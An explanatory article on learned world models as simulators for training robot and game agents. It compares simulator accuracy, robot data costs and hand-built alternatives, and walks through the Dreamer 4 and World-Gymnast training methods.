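# World models as simulators for training agents, and whether complex environments can be simulated accurately

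## What a world model is and how one can stand in for an environment

A world model is a program that learns from recordings of an environment to predict what will happen next, given what has happened so far and an action an agent might take. If the predictions are good enough, the agent can interact with the world model instead of the real environment. A world model used this way is a learned simulator, whereas a hand-built simulator, such as a physics engine or a game engine, follows rules that people wrote.

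The survey *World Models* (2026) warns against equating a world model with a perfect simulator. A world model's usefulness depends on whether it captures the parts of the environment that matter for prediction and control, and much of the difficulty is in identifying those parts.

### The loop between agent and environment

Suppose a robot arm has to put a lemon in a bowl. At each moment, the environment's state includes the position and speed of every joint, the lemon and the bowl, as well as the lemon's weight and the friction of the gripper's pads. The arm's controller receives an observation rather than the state itself, here a camera image and the joint sensor readings, and responds with an action, such as a command to move the gripper two centimetres left. The action changes the state, which produces a new observation, and the loop repeats. The environment may also return a reward,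 a number that scores progress on the task. A simple reward is 1 when the lemon comes to rest in the bowl and 0 at every other step. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds these models, traces the technical meaning of "world model" to this loop.

The policy is the rule that chooses actions from observations, and it is now usually a neural network. A rollout is one run through the loop, with all its actions and resulting observations, and its horizon is the number of steps in it. If an arm issues ten commands a second and spends twenty seconds on the lemon, the rollout has a horizon of 200.

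The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′, given the current state s and the action a. It uses probabilities because the same command, from what looks like the same state, can have different results. For example, a grasped lemon sometimes slips. A world model is an estimate of T from data, written T̂. To produce an imagined rollout, one starts from a real situation, lets the policy choose an action, draws the next state from T̂, and repeats. From the second step on, the policy is responding to the model's own output. According to Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, many world models look strong when they predict from real observations but degrade sharply when they run on their own predictions.

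T̂ needs the state, but the camera does not supply it, a problem called partial observability. When the gripper passes in front of the bowl, the image no longer shows whether the lemon is inside, and no single image shows how heavy the lemon is or how fast it is moving. Practical world models therefore use the history h_t = (o_0, a_0, …, o_t), every observation and action so far, to estimate p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t), the probability of the next observation. Two successive images show speed, and an image from three seconds ago shows where the bowl was. Many world models first compress each observation into a latent state, a short internal code, and make their predictions in that code. In robotics, however, most predict video directly because camera images are the form of state that robots most commonly have, as Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Model for Robot Learning*.

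Unlike a mere forecaster, a world model must also give the probability of each outcome when the agent sets the action itself. Yu and colleagues write this, in notation borrowed from causal inference, as P(o_{t+1:t+H} | h_t, do(a_{t:t+H−1})), where H is the number of steps ahead. Recordings contain only what happened under whoever was controlling the arm. If the human operator closed the gripper only when it was well aligned, a model could learn that closing the gripper lifts the lemon, and would then predict a successful lift from a badly aligned grip too. Recordings determine the probabilities the agent needs only if they include enough of the alternative actions (called good coverage) and if no hidden factor influenced both the operator's choices and the results.

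### Two ways to train a policy

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The policy attempts the task many times, and the algorithm adds up the reward from each attempt, then adjusts the network so that the actions from better attempts become more likely. Formally, it seeks the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t], where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount, usually just below 1, that makes early reward count for more. If the attempt ends when the lemon lands in the bowl, J(π) is roughly the success rate. Nobody has to show the arm how to grip, but learning takes a very large number of attempts, most of them failures in the early stages. A learned simulator can provide a place to run them.

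Supervised fine-tuning trains a policy on human demonstrations, so the policy doesn't have to attempt the task itself. Operators steer the arm through the task while software records the camera images and the operators' actions. An algorithm then trains the network to output the operator's action for each recorded observation. Many current robot policies learn this way, including vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which start from a large model of images and text and turn an instruction and camera views into movements. The demonstrations don't show what happens when the robot departs from what the operators did. If no operator dropped the lemon, the policy has no example of recovering from a drop. Engineers therefore often start with supervised fine-tuning, to get a policy that succeeds some of the time, and then use reinforcement learning.

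### Three uses of a world model

An agent can use a world model to plan its actions. Before the arm moves, the controller proposes a handful of candidate movements, the world model generates a rollout for each, and the controller carries out the one that ends best. Engineers can instead train the policy in the world model beforehand, then run the arm without the model. They can also evaluate a finished policy by running it a few hundred times in simulation and counting how often the lemon ends up in the bowl. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds two more uses, producing datasets and interacting directly with a person.

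Model errors have different effects in each case. A planner that chooses badly gets a new camera image a moment later and can choose again, whereas an error during training affects the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it searches for behavior that scores well. If T̂ predicts better outcomes in some situations than the real environment would produce, the search tends to favor those situations (model exploitation). Training is therefore the most demanding use, and it determines whether simulated practice can replace real practice. Evaluation matters mainly as a test of accuracy, because the difference between success rates in the simulator and on the real arm measures the model's error in terms of task success, which people care about.

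### Where the idea came from

World Labs traces the term "world model" to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. The clearest early example in machine learning is Dyna, from 1990–91. Sutton described it in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* as a learner that alternates between real and imagined experience. It takes a step in the world, updates its model of the world, takes k more steps inside the model, and applies the same learning rule to both kinds of experience. He tested it in a maze on a six-by-nine grid with a reward only at the goal. With k = 0 (ordinary trial and error), each trip to the goal added a single step to what the learner knew. With k = 100, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip.

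Sutton also changed the maze partway through. When he blocked the short path and opened a longer one, one version of Dyna earned almost no further reward, while two others found the new route after about 800 steps. When he left the old route open and added a shortcut, only the version with a bonus for trying actions it had not taken for a long time found it. An agent cannot discover a shortcut by practicing inside a model that lacks it. Sutton acknowledged that the setting was tiny, with a fully visible state and a world model that fitted in a table.

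Also in 1990, Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, proposed a pair of neural networks with memory. The model network predicts the next inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" signals, and the controller network learns by tracing predicted pain back through the model to the actions that caused it. In one experiment, the controller had to balance a pole on a cart without information about speeds, a case of partial observability. The best results came when his students replaced the learned model with the exact equations of the cart and pole, and some trials then lasted more than 1,000 steps, compared with an average of about 25 before learning. Schmidhuber also described a problem he called deadlock, in which a flawed model leads the controller to repeat one action forever, so the model never gets the data that would correct it. The phrase "world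 model" was already in wider use. Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, planned through a chain of learned models and tried the method on a robotics task.

The term now covers much more than this. Yu and colleagues explain the shift partly by the data. Video is plentiful, while recordings with reliable labels for actions and rewards are scarce, so researchers trained large models to predict video and began to call those world models too. Once some of these models accepted actions step by step, it was natural to treat them as environments. Yu and colleagues count at least six kinds of object now called world models. World Labs sorts them by output into renderers, which produce images for human eyes, simulators, which produce a physically faithful state, and planners, which produce actions. Its claim that nobody should trust a renderer to train a robot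 seems too sweeping, given how many projects in the survey by Yu and colleagues trained robot policies inside video models, but the worry behind it is sound. Hou and colleagues give a more useful definition, in which a world model must predict how the future changes with the robot's actions, not just produce plausible video.

### Four senses of "accurate"

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, whose agents learned partly inside models of video games, gave the condition for substitution. The world model must be "sufficiently accurate for its purpose, and complete enough for the problem at hand". This is right, but it leaves open what accuracy is, and people use the word in at least four ways:

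- The simulator looks real. A viewer, or a score for video realism, cannot tell its output from a recording.
- It predicts the exact course of events. Given the same start and the same commands, the simulated lemon goes where the real lemon goes.
- It gets the statistics of outcomes right. If Ĵ(π) is the return that policy π earns in the simulator, then Ĵ(π) is close to J(π).
- It ranks policies correctly, so that Ĵ(π₁) > Ĵ(π₂) whenever J(π₁) > J(π₂). This is decision accuracy.

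Suppose two policies try to put the lemon in the bowl, one by gripping it from above and the other by scooping it from the side, and four simulators estimate each policy's success rate.

| | Grip from above | Scoop from the side |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm | 80% | 60% |
| Simulator with sharp video that mostly ignores gripper commands | 95% | 95% |
| Simulator with blurry video and surfaces that are too slippery | 50% | 30% |
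| Simulator with the right odds of a bounce, but wrong about individual bounces | 80% | 60% |
| Simulator that reproduces recorded grips exactly, with no recordings of scooping | 80% | 90% |

The sharp simulator produces the best-looking video but is useless for choosing between the policies. Yu and colleagues use a similar invented case, a video model that shows the same smooth grasp whatever the command. The blurry simulator gets both success rates badly wrong but still ranks the better policy first. The simulator with the right odds fails at exact prediction, which may be unavoidable for a lemon that strikes the rim of the bowl, since a difference too small for any camera to resolve can decide which way it falls. It can still be used for training, because a policy needs to learn what usually happens. The last simulator is the dangerous one because it would pass every comparison with the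 recordings, yet it rates the worse policy higher.

In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) used video world models to choose actions for a simulated robot arm whose tip had to reach a target. The model generates a video for each candidate action, and the planner favours the action whose video ends with the tip closest to the target. In one scene, the standard model produced a sharp video of the tip reaching the target, but the arm missed when it carried out the action. After the team applied its correction method, CURE, the arm in the video was blurred and ghosted, but the planner chose the best available action. Overall, the standard model's videos were much more realistic than the corrected model's (22 against 80 on a distance measure where lower is better), yet the standard model's regret, the shortfall from the best available action,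 was 3.1 times higher.

The video model accounts for only part of that gap, because CURE can also collect extra training clips and average more rollouts. A second result avoids this problem. Kim and colleagues compared decisions made by the same model on a block-pushing task. They found essentially no correlation (about −0.03) between regret and a standard score that compares generated frames with real ones pixel by pixel. This is probably because most pixels show the table, so a prediction can be right about nearly all of them and wrong about the few that decide the outcome. The main model had only 28 million parameters, and each decision involved one action, though the team reports that its findings held for other sizes and designs.

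Researchers still don't measure decision accuracy often enough. In roughly forty papers on using world models for evaluation, training or data, Yu and colleagues found that the two most common forms of evidence were closeness to recorded video and the final success of the trained policy. Only about a dozen papers checked whether the model ranked policies as reality does. Almost none measured how far the real return of a policy trained inside the model falls short of the return the model predicts, Ĵ(π) − J(π). A good ranking cannot replace that measurement, because a ranking covers a fixed set of policies and training produces new ones. A simulator might rank the gripping and scooping policies correctly but also let the gripper pass through the side of the bowl. Neither policy tries this, so the ranking test misses the flaw, but reinforcement learning may well find it.

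## Why learn a simulator instead of building one or practising in the real world

The case for learned simulators is mainly economic. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, a position paper, argues it at length. It rests on five premises:

1. Agents trained by reinforcement learning surpass people where practice is cheap.
2. In robotics, practice is expensive.
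3. Copying recorded demonstrations does not make up for the missing practice.
4. Simulators that people write by hand depart too far from reality on many of the tasks that matter.
5. A model can learn to simulate the environment from data that cost less than the practice it replaces.

If all five hold, an agent should do most of its practice in a world model and use the real environment mainly to collect data and check results. Almost everyone agrees that robot practice is expensive. The main disagreements are about how good the alternatives are and whether a model can learn enough from the existing data.

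### What cheap practice has achieved

Yang's examples of superhuman or near-superhuman agents come from Go, mathematics olympiads and programming contests, where an agent can easily make millions of attempts. Yang infers that the learning algorithms are already good enough and that robots are held back because they can't make attempts as easily. Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues more broadly that human-made data are running out as a source of progress and that agents will have to learn mostly from their own experience. This argument applies to practice both in simulators and in the real world.

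The pattern is real, but practice in these domains is also exact. A Go program practises under the actual rules of Go, and a proof checker checks proofs exactly. A learned simulator of a kitchen would make practice easy but only approximate, so success at Go is weak evidence that such practice works.

### The price of a real trial

If each attempt to put the lemon in the bowl takes twenty seconds, plus ten to reset the scene, a hundred thousand attempts take 833 hours, or five weeks of continuous work for one arm. Someone also has to pick up the lemon whenever it falls on the floor. This is feasible for a single skill. QT-Opt, a 2018 project that taught robots to grasp by trial and error, recorded 580,000 attempts in 800 hours, according to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Training on real robots becomes impractical when every new skill needs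 hundreds of hours, and when an untrained policy can break the robot or whatever is near it.

Even testing models on real robots is slow. Li Yonglu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University described an evaluation of 100 models that took dozens of people and about a hundred robots two months, working in two shifts, with only twenty trials per task (喻, 2026, *具身数采隐性账本高昂*).

Yang describes a less obvious problem with training on real robots. In large training runs, many robots act while a central learner keeps updating the policy, so the policy has changed by the time a result arrives. The learner corrects for this by weighting each result by π_θ(a | o) / π_old(a | o), the probability of the action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. This ratio can grow or shrink exponentially with the number of updates in between. If each update makes an action 5% more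 likely, the ratio after fifty updates is about 11. Common algorithms limit the influence of results whose ratios are far from 1, so they learn little from them. Without the limit, a few results would outweigh all the others. Engineers could make the learner wait for the robots, but training would then go only as fast as the robots can act.

### How scarce robot data are

Language models learned from text that people had already written. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good, accessible text, and notes that robotics has no equivalent stock. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) reports that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data for a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset then reported held about one year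 of recordings.

Data collection has since become much faster. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI gathered over 100,000 hours in a year. In *GEN-1*, the robotics company Generalist reports having over half a million hours of "physical interaction data", but people wearing sensor-equipped pincers recorded it, and the pretraining set contains no robot data. The public datasets are much smaller.

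| Collection | Hours | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images behind a large vision-language model (Goldberg) | about 880 million | Writing and pictures |
| YouTube (Goldberg) | about 310 million | Video, without robot commands |
| Generalist's pretraining data | over 500,000 | People's hands at work |
| Scale AI's collection in one year (IBM) | over 100,000 | Robotics data of several kinds |
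| Pool of six open dataset families (Ye and colleagues) | 10,208 | Robot movements, some simulated |
| AgiBot World, a large open dataset (Ye and colleagues) | 2,976 | Real robots |

Half a million hours is about 57 years, so if recordings of human hands count, Goldberg's ratio of 100,000 to 1 has fallen to roughly 1,750 to 1. The ratio may not matter much, because nobody knows how many hours a capable robot needs. Specialists on a panel in 虎嗅网's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026) said that many of the industry's targets are converted from the token counts of language models, and that nobody can yet confirm or refute these targets. One of them said that 100 kilometres on an empty road may teach a model less than one plastic bag at a street market.

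Recordings cost more when they more closely match a robot's own movements. In China, an hour of teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control, sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan, according to 喻's report. An hour recorded with portable devices costs 100 to 200 yuan. First-person video can cost as little as 40 to 50 yuan, plus about the same for processing, although an expert cited in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) put preparation at 500 to 700 yuan. In the United States, the data company Encord charges up to $1,000 an hour, according to *How to train your robot, over and over*.

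Teleoperation may cost even more than its price suggests. insidecm's *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* estimates the cost from AgiBot's public statements. Each robot needs at least one operator, and a busy station yields only about 36 minutes of usable recordings a day. At that rate, labour and equipment cost 740 to 890 yuan per usable hour. At the whole facility's average output, they cost 3,990 to 4,800 yuan. The higher estimate assumes that AgiBot published roughly all the data it had collected, which may not be true.

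An AgiBot executive, who has a stake in the answer, estimates that robots need about 100 million hours of data to become as general as an early chatbot. At 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, that would cost roughly $7 billion to $15 billion, about as much as investors put into robotics in 2026. If the estimate is anywhere near right, cost alone doesn't rule out collecting the data.

### What demonstrations leave out

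The data is short of failures as well as hours, because operators mostly succeed and the collection system often discards their failed attempts. insidecm describes a Chinese site where operators redo failed takes and the lost time doesn't count towards their quota. Ye and colleagues list failure and recovery data among the field's main gaps.

They also describe a clothes-folding project, PrimeBot, in which extra expert demonstrations brought diminishing returns, while human corrections at the points where the policy failed kept improving it. This supports Yang's claim that copying experts is not enough, but it also shows that a policy can learn from failure without a simulator. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder objects that people cannot supply such corrections for every new task, and expects reinforcement learning to take over. That shift seems likely for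 tasks that demand very high reliability, but is less obvious for other tasks.

### Hand-built simulators with randomised conditions

A physics engine calculates forces and movements from equations, in small time steps. Since engineers never know the real friction or lighting exactly, they train the policy across a range of settings, a method called domain randomisation. Training maximises the average of J_ξ(π) over many choices of settings ξ, where J_ξ(π) is the expected return of policy π under ξ. Engineers hope that the real settings fall within the range.

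Practising in simulation works very well for walking. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* describes how the robotics company Figure had a digital copy of its humanoid make millions of attempts, collecting "years of simulated demonstrations in a few hours". The physical robot could then walk. A walking robot has advantages that a robot hand lacks. Its makers know its body precisely, the floor is usually rigid, and the next step can often correct a bad one.

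*SuperMimic*, a project on whole-body humanoid control, collected experience in a standard physics engine, fitted a world model to it, and trained a policy through short rollouts in the world model. After three hours of training on one graphics processor, the policy scored higher than SONIC, a leading system that had trained for seven days on 128 processors. The policy also ran on a real robot. The world model made training more efficient, but it learned its physics from the engine, so it could not correct the engine's mistakes.

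Handling objects is harder because small errors change the outcome. Two fingers that each press on a lemon with force N can hold it by friction only if 2μN is at least its weight, where μ measures how well the surfaces grip. A 100-gram lemon weighs 0.98 newtons. If each finger presses with 1.1 newtons and the simulator sets μ to 0.5, friction can support 1.1 newtons and the simulated lemon stays in place. If the real μ is 0.4, the same grip can support only 0.88 newtons and the real lemon falls. Goldberg also cites tiny deformations and constantly changing contacts between edges and surfaces, and notes that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Randomising μ during training teaches the policy to squeeze harder, which is fine for a lemon but could damage a ripe strawberry.

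Cloth has no fixed shape, so an engine has to track thousands of connected points and every place where the fabric touches itself. Liquids split and merge, and calculating their motion accurately can be so slow that the simulator is no longer cheap to run. Someone also has to build each scene with the right shapes, weights, joints and surfaces. Lorica (2026) points out in *I changed my mind about world models* that this takes a lot of labour whenever the simulation must capture the properties that determine whether the agent succeeds.

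Even so, simulated demonstrations can produce some real skill at handling objects, though it can be far from reliable. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, trained a policy on about 800 simulated demonstrations for each of four tasks, including opening a drawer and putting a strawberry in a bowl. They randomised textures, lighting, camera positions and object placement. Without any real demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 14 of 40 trials on a real arm (35%), against 10 of 40 (25%) for a different type of policy trained on 50 real demonstrations per task. The margin is only four trials, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator, because the simulation-trained policy started from a large model already trained on video.

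### Rebuilding real scenes

Another option is to reconstruct the real task inside a simulator. In July 2026 World Labs acquired SceniX, a robotics simulation company, and published early results in *Building Worlds That Train Robots*. The system captures the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations, then turns them into an interactive simulation. The team checks the simulation by running the same sequence of commands there and on the real robot, then comparing the results. It then varies the objects, clutter, lighting and physics to create thousands of versions for training.

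World Labs reports that policies trained without real-world training data transferred to several kinds of robot. Five of them, including one that plugs and unplugs cables and another that moves test tubes, each ran for an hour without human intervention. This is better evidence than a short demonstration video, and cables are difficult to simulate with a physics engine. But World Labs sells the technology, and it reports neither the number of attempts in those hours nor a comparison with policies trained another way. Its claim of "zero real-world training data" also applies only to the policies, since the simulation depends on measurements and demonstrations from the real task.

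Reconstructing scenes in a traditional simulator is probably the strongest alternative to learning a simulator entirely from recordings. A traditional simulator stores every object's position, so it can calculate contacts, forces and success exactly, whereas a video model needs a separate reward model to score its output. Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" that reconstruction will win. The main uncertainty is how much work each new scene will take. World Labs' system already uses generative models to build its scenes, so the boundary between learned and hand-built simulators is becoming less clear.

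### Simply collecting more real data

Yang overstates the case in concluding that learned world models are the only scalable path, after dismissing scaled-up real interaction in a single sentence as too expensive and unsafe. Generalist's *Beyond World Models* argues that calling robot data scarce is "not a long-term view". After pretraining on recordings of people's hands, Generalist's GEN-1 system needed only about an hour of robot data for each task it demonstrated. UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, reports that its HumanEgo system averaged 92.5% success on four real tasks after training on 30 minutes of human video per task, which was better than training on the same amount of teleoperation time.

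Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that already do useful work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Such work funds the data collection and exposes robots to real failures, but the data covers only jobs that robots can already do. The roboticist Alan Fern, quoted by Rest of World, calls the idea that much larger collections will produce a general-purpose robot "just very unproven".

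The same real-world recordings can train both a policy and a world model, so training directly on real data and learning a simulator compete for engineers' attention more than for data. The practical question is how much a simulator adds once the data exist.

### The circularity objection

Yang's premises seem to conflict. If robot data are too scarce to train a good policy, they may also be too scarce to train a good simulator. Both would also have the same gaps. If no lemon slips in the recordings, neither the policy nor the world model can learn about slips.

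Imagined rollouts come from a model's training data plus random numbers, so they cannot contain more information about the real environment's transition function than the data does. In information theory, this is written I(T; imagined rollouts) ≤ I(T; D), where T is the real transition function, D is all the data used to train the model, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Imagined practice can still be useful, as it was for Sutton's Dyna, because an agent may not have worked out everything that its data imply.

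Huang Darong, an entrepreneur who works in robot data, makes a practical version of the objection in DoNews' *机器人的数据生意* (2026). Huang argues that self-driving companies could use synthetic data well only after their cars had driven on many real roads, whereas robot models still have little data on things like how a cup slips from a hand. Huang warns that simulation at this stage easily produces video that looks reasonable but doesn't make a robot reliable. Huang has a commercial interest in real data, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that interest.

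One reason to learn a simulator is that it can be trained on attempts that no policy should copy. A recording of a robot dropping a lemon still shows how lemons fall. One release that Ye and colleagues describe contains 600 human demonstrations and 3,118 attempts by trained policies, of which 2,288 failed. Those failures are of little use for plain imitation, but a world model needs examples like them.

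The more important reply is that D need not consist mainly of robot data. A model can learn most of what it needs from general video, which already shows things falling, folding and spilling. A small amount of robot data can then connect those events to the robot's commands. DreamDojo, a robot world model from a team led by Nvidia, was first trained on 44,000 hours of first-person human video, about fifteen times the length of AgiBot World, and then trained further for particular robots. The team reports strong generalisation to new objects and environments, according to VentureBeat's *Nvidia releases DreamDojo, a robot world model*. Yang also suggests using recordings with known actions to train a second model that infers the action between two frames, then using that model to label ordinary video. In video games, at least, this can work well with a small share of labelled recordings.

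For the reply to hold, it must be possible to split the prediction into two parts. Let m be the movement and force that the gripper applies to an object. Then

p(o′ | h, a) = Σ_m p(m | h, a) · p(o′ | h, m),

where h is the history, a the command and o′ the next observation. Robot data teach the first factor, what the gripper does when it receives a command. Video teaches the second, what objects do when something pushes or grips them. The first should need far less data, because it mostly concerns one machine rather than every object in the world.

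This works only if m captures everything about the command that affects the result and video reveals m, and neither is guaranteed. A camera doesn't record how hard a hand squeezes, and Goldberg notes that even recovering precise finger movements from ordinary video is still an unsolved problem. Skin and rubber pads also grip differently, so the second factor may change when a gripper replaces a hand. The specialists on the 虎嗅网 panel said that human video lacks information about a robot's physical contact with objects and has to be combined with data from instrumented devices and real robots.

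The video must also include the failures and recoveries that robot recordings lack. Videos of people show some failures, such as dropped objects, but World Labs argues that even internet-scale video doesn't systematically cover the physical properties, robot states and failure conditions that training requires. Yang concedes that nobody understands well how these models generalise, and that a video model may fail when it starts from an unfamiliar scene.

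The amount of robot data needed at the end must also stay small, and the evidence on this is mixed. EconoTimes points out that EgoScale, another project that reported gains from human video, also used matched human and robot demonstrations followed by further robot training. Yang proposes to keep running the policy on the real robot and feed the results back into the world model, which would fill gaps as they appear. This is a sensible answer to the circularity objection, but it saves money only if the corrections take much less robot time than training on the robot from the start.

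## How a learned simulator is built and an agent trained inside it

Dreamer 4 and World-Gymnast are two complete methods for training an agent in a learned simulator. Dreamer 4, from September 2025, learns to predict the video game Minecraft and then learns to play it inside its own predictions. World-Gymnast, from February 2026, connects three existing models: a robot policy, a video model that simulates the robot's surroundings, and a vision-language model that labels each attempt a success or a failure.

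### Dreamer 4: compressing the frames

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, with their mouse movements and key presses. The recordings have 20 frames a second at 640 by 360 pixels, which is a lot to predict directly. A network called the tokenizer, with 400 million parameters, therefore learns to compress each frame into a latent state of 256 short lists of numbers. Its encoder produces this code and its decoder rebuilds the frame. The loss is

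L = L_MSE + 0.2 · L_LPIPS,

where L_MSE is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, and L_LPIPS compares the two images through the features that another vision network extracts from them. During training, the software also hides a random share of each frame, up to 90%, and the tokenizer has to fill in the rest. Hafner and colleagues found that this made the scenes in the generated videos more consistent.

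### Generating the next frame from noise

A second network, with 1.6 billion parameters, predicts the next code from past codes and actions. Dreamer 4 uses flow matching, which is closely related to the diffusion methods behind most image generators, to draw one possible outcome at a time. Predicting a single best guess works badly when several outcomes are possible. If a grasped lemon slips three times in ten, the guess with the smallest squared error is a blend of a held lemon and a falling one.

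Let z_1 be the true code of the next frame and z_0 a set of random numbers of the same size. Training mixes the two:

z_τ = (1 − τ) z_0 + τ z_1.

The signal level τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean code z_1), and the network learns to recover z_1 from a mixture of the two. To generate a frame, it starts from fresh noise and removes the noise over several passes. Different starting noise produces different frames, so a well-trained model should show the lemon being dropped in about three out of ten rollouts.

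Each pass produces an estimate ẑ_1 of the finished code, and the mixture moves part of the way towards it:

z_{τ+d} = z_τ + d · (ẑ_1 − z_τ) / (1 − τ),

where d is the step size. With d = 1/4, the first pass covers a quarter of the distance, the second a third of what remains, the third half, and the fourth all of it. Typical diffusion models need 64 or more passes because the best direction changes along the way, so a long step in the initial direction misses.

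Dreamer 4 gets by with four because of a technique called shortcut training. The network receives d as an input and learns that one step of size d should end where two steps of size d/2 would. It learns the smallest step from real data, and each larger step from its own predictions for steps half as long:

- Smallest step: L = w(τ) · ‖ẑ_1 − z_1‖²
- Larger steps: L = w(τ) · (1 − τ)² · ‖v − (v′ + v″)/2‖²

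Here v is the direction of the single step, and v′ and v″ are the directions of the two half-size steps. The weight w(τ) = 0.9τ + 0.1 is smaller for very noisy mixtures, from which the network can learn little beyond the average frame.

### Limiting drift

Each generated frame becomes an input for the next, so small errors can compound. Many flow models predict the velocity z_1 − z_0, the difference between the clean code and the noise. Because this target includes the noise, the network has to output a lot of fine random detail. Slight errors in that detail stay in the frame and affect later ones. Dreamer 4 instead predicts the clean code, which has more structure, and Hafner and colleagues suggest that this leaves fewer such errors.

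They tested the design by adding one change at a time and generating 20-second videos:

| Design (each row adds to the one above) | Frames per second on one GPU | Video error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 passes per frame | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 passes per frame | 9.1 | 875 |
| Shortcut training | 9.1 | 329 |
| Network outputs the clean code | 9.1 | 326 |
| Loss measured on the clean code | 9.1 | 151 |
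| Less weight on very noisy mixtures | 9.1 | 102 |
| Complete model, with a faster architecture and more detail per frame | 21.4 | 57 |

Changing what the network outputs made almost no difference by itself. The error halved only when the team also measured the loss on the clean code. The complete model with velocity prediction scored 124, so the benefit persists after the other improvements. The error measure compares the statistics of generated and real clips, so it shows that the videos kept looking like Minecraft, but not that they responded correctly to the player's actions.

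Dreamer 4 also trains with a different random noise level on each frame in a sequence, so the network learns to predict from an imperfect history. When it generates video, it adds a little noise to the frames it has already produced, which masks small flaws and makes the history resemble the training data. The noise can't repair a large error, such as a missing object. The network also has access to only the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, so it can lose information about anything that has been out of view for longer.

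### Learning to act inside the predictions

In the second phase, the team adds an input that specifies one of 20 tasks, along with two small output networks called heads. The policy head learns to copy the recorded players, and the reward head learns to predict when the game registered a task as complete. From the network's internal state h_t, both predict the current step and the next eight:

L = −Σ_{n=0}^{8} [ln p(a_{t+n} | h_t) + ln p(r_{t+n} | h_t)].

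The loss is low when the heads assign high probability to the actions the player took and the rewards that followed.

Two precautions keep the world model from predicting success too often. The part that predicts frames does not receive the task as input, because it might otherwise learn that iron tends to turn up whenever the task is to find iron. Half of the training clips show a player completing a task, and the team excludes these from the frame-prediction loss because training mostly on successes would bias the predictions toward them.

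The third phase is reinforcement learning without further interaction with the game. Each rollout starts from a recorded moment. The policy head chooses an action, the world model generates the next code, the reward head scores it, and the cycle repeats. The team trains the policy head and a new value head and freezes the rest of the network.

The value head is necessary because imagined rollouts are much shorter than the task. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond. The value head estimates the discounted reward still to come from any state, and in its simplest form the return of a T-step rollout is

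R = r_0 + γ r_1 + … + γ^{T−1} r_{T−1} + γ^T v_T,

where v_T is the value head's estimate for the final state and γ = 0.997. Suppose a 64-step rollout earns nothing but ends in a state with a value of 0.6. Its return is 0.997^64 × 0.6, or about 0.50, so the policy gets credit for reaching a promising position. Dreamer 4 averages several such returns, which switch to the value head's estimate at different steps.

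The value head learns from imagined rollouts too, so the world model's errors affect its estimates. Discounting also reduces a reward 1,000 steps away (50 seconds of play) to 5% of its value, so a fixed sequence of task prompts leads the agent through intermediate goals during play.

The advantage A_t = R_t − v_t measures how much better a rollout went than the value head expected. Dreamer 4 uses only its sign. It puts states with an advantage of zero or more in a set D⁺ and the others in D⁻, then minimises

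L = −½ · mean_{D⁺}[ln π(a | s)] + ½ · mean_{D⁻}[ln π(a | s)] + 0.3 · mean[KL(π ‖ π_prior)].

The first term makes better-than-expected actions more likely, and the second makes the others less likely. The third penalises the policy for moving away from π_prior, a frozen copy that imitates the human players.

This design probably also limits model exploitation. If an error in the world model produces a huge imagined reward, that rollout counts no more than one that went slightly better than expected. The penalty keeps the agent near recorded behaviour, where the world model has the best coverage, but it also gives the agent less freedom to discover strategies that no player tried.

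### World-Gymnast: practising from a single image

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, start with a VLA policy that has already learned from human demonstrations. The simulator is a diffusion model with 609 million parameters, trained on recordings from many kinds of robots. It takes up to 20 recent frames and the next command, and generates the next frame in ten passes. Training repeats four steps:

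1. The software picks a starting image and an instruction, such as "put carrot on plate".
2. The policy makes eight attempts in the video model, each up to 40 steps long. The software makes its choice of actions more random than usual so that the attempts differ.
3. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, receives frames from each video and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Its prompt warns that generated video may contain artifacts.
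4. The algorithm compares the eight scores and adjusts the policy.

The last step uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no value head because the group's average serves as the expected score. The advantage of rollout k is

Â_k = (r_k − μ) / σ,

where r_k is its score, and μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. With two successes in eight, μ = 0.25 and σ = √[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 7] = 0.46. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.46 = +1.62 and each failure gets −0.25/0.46 = −0.54.

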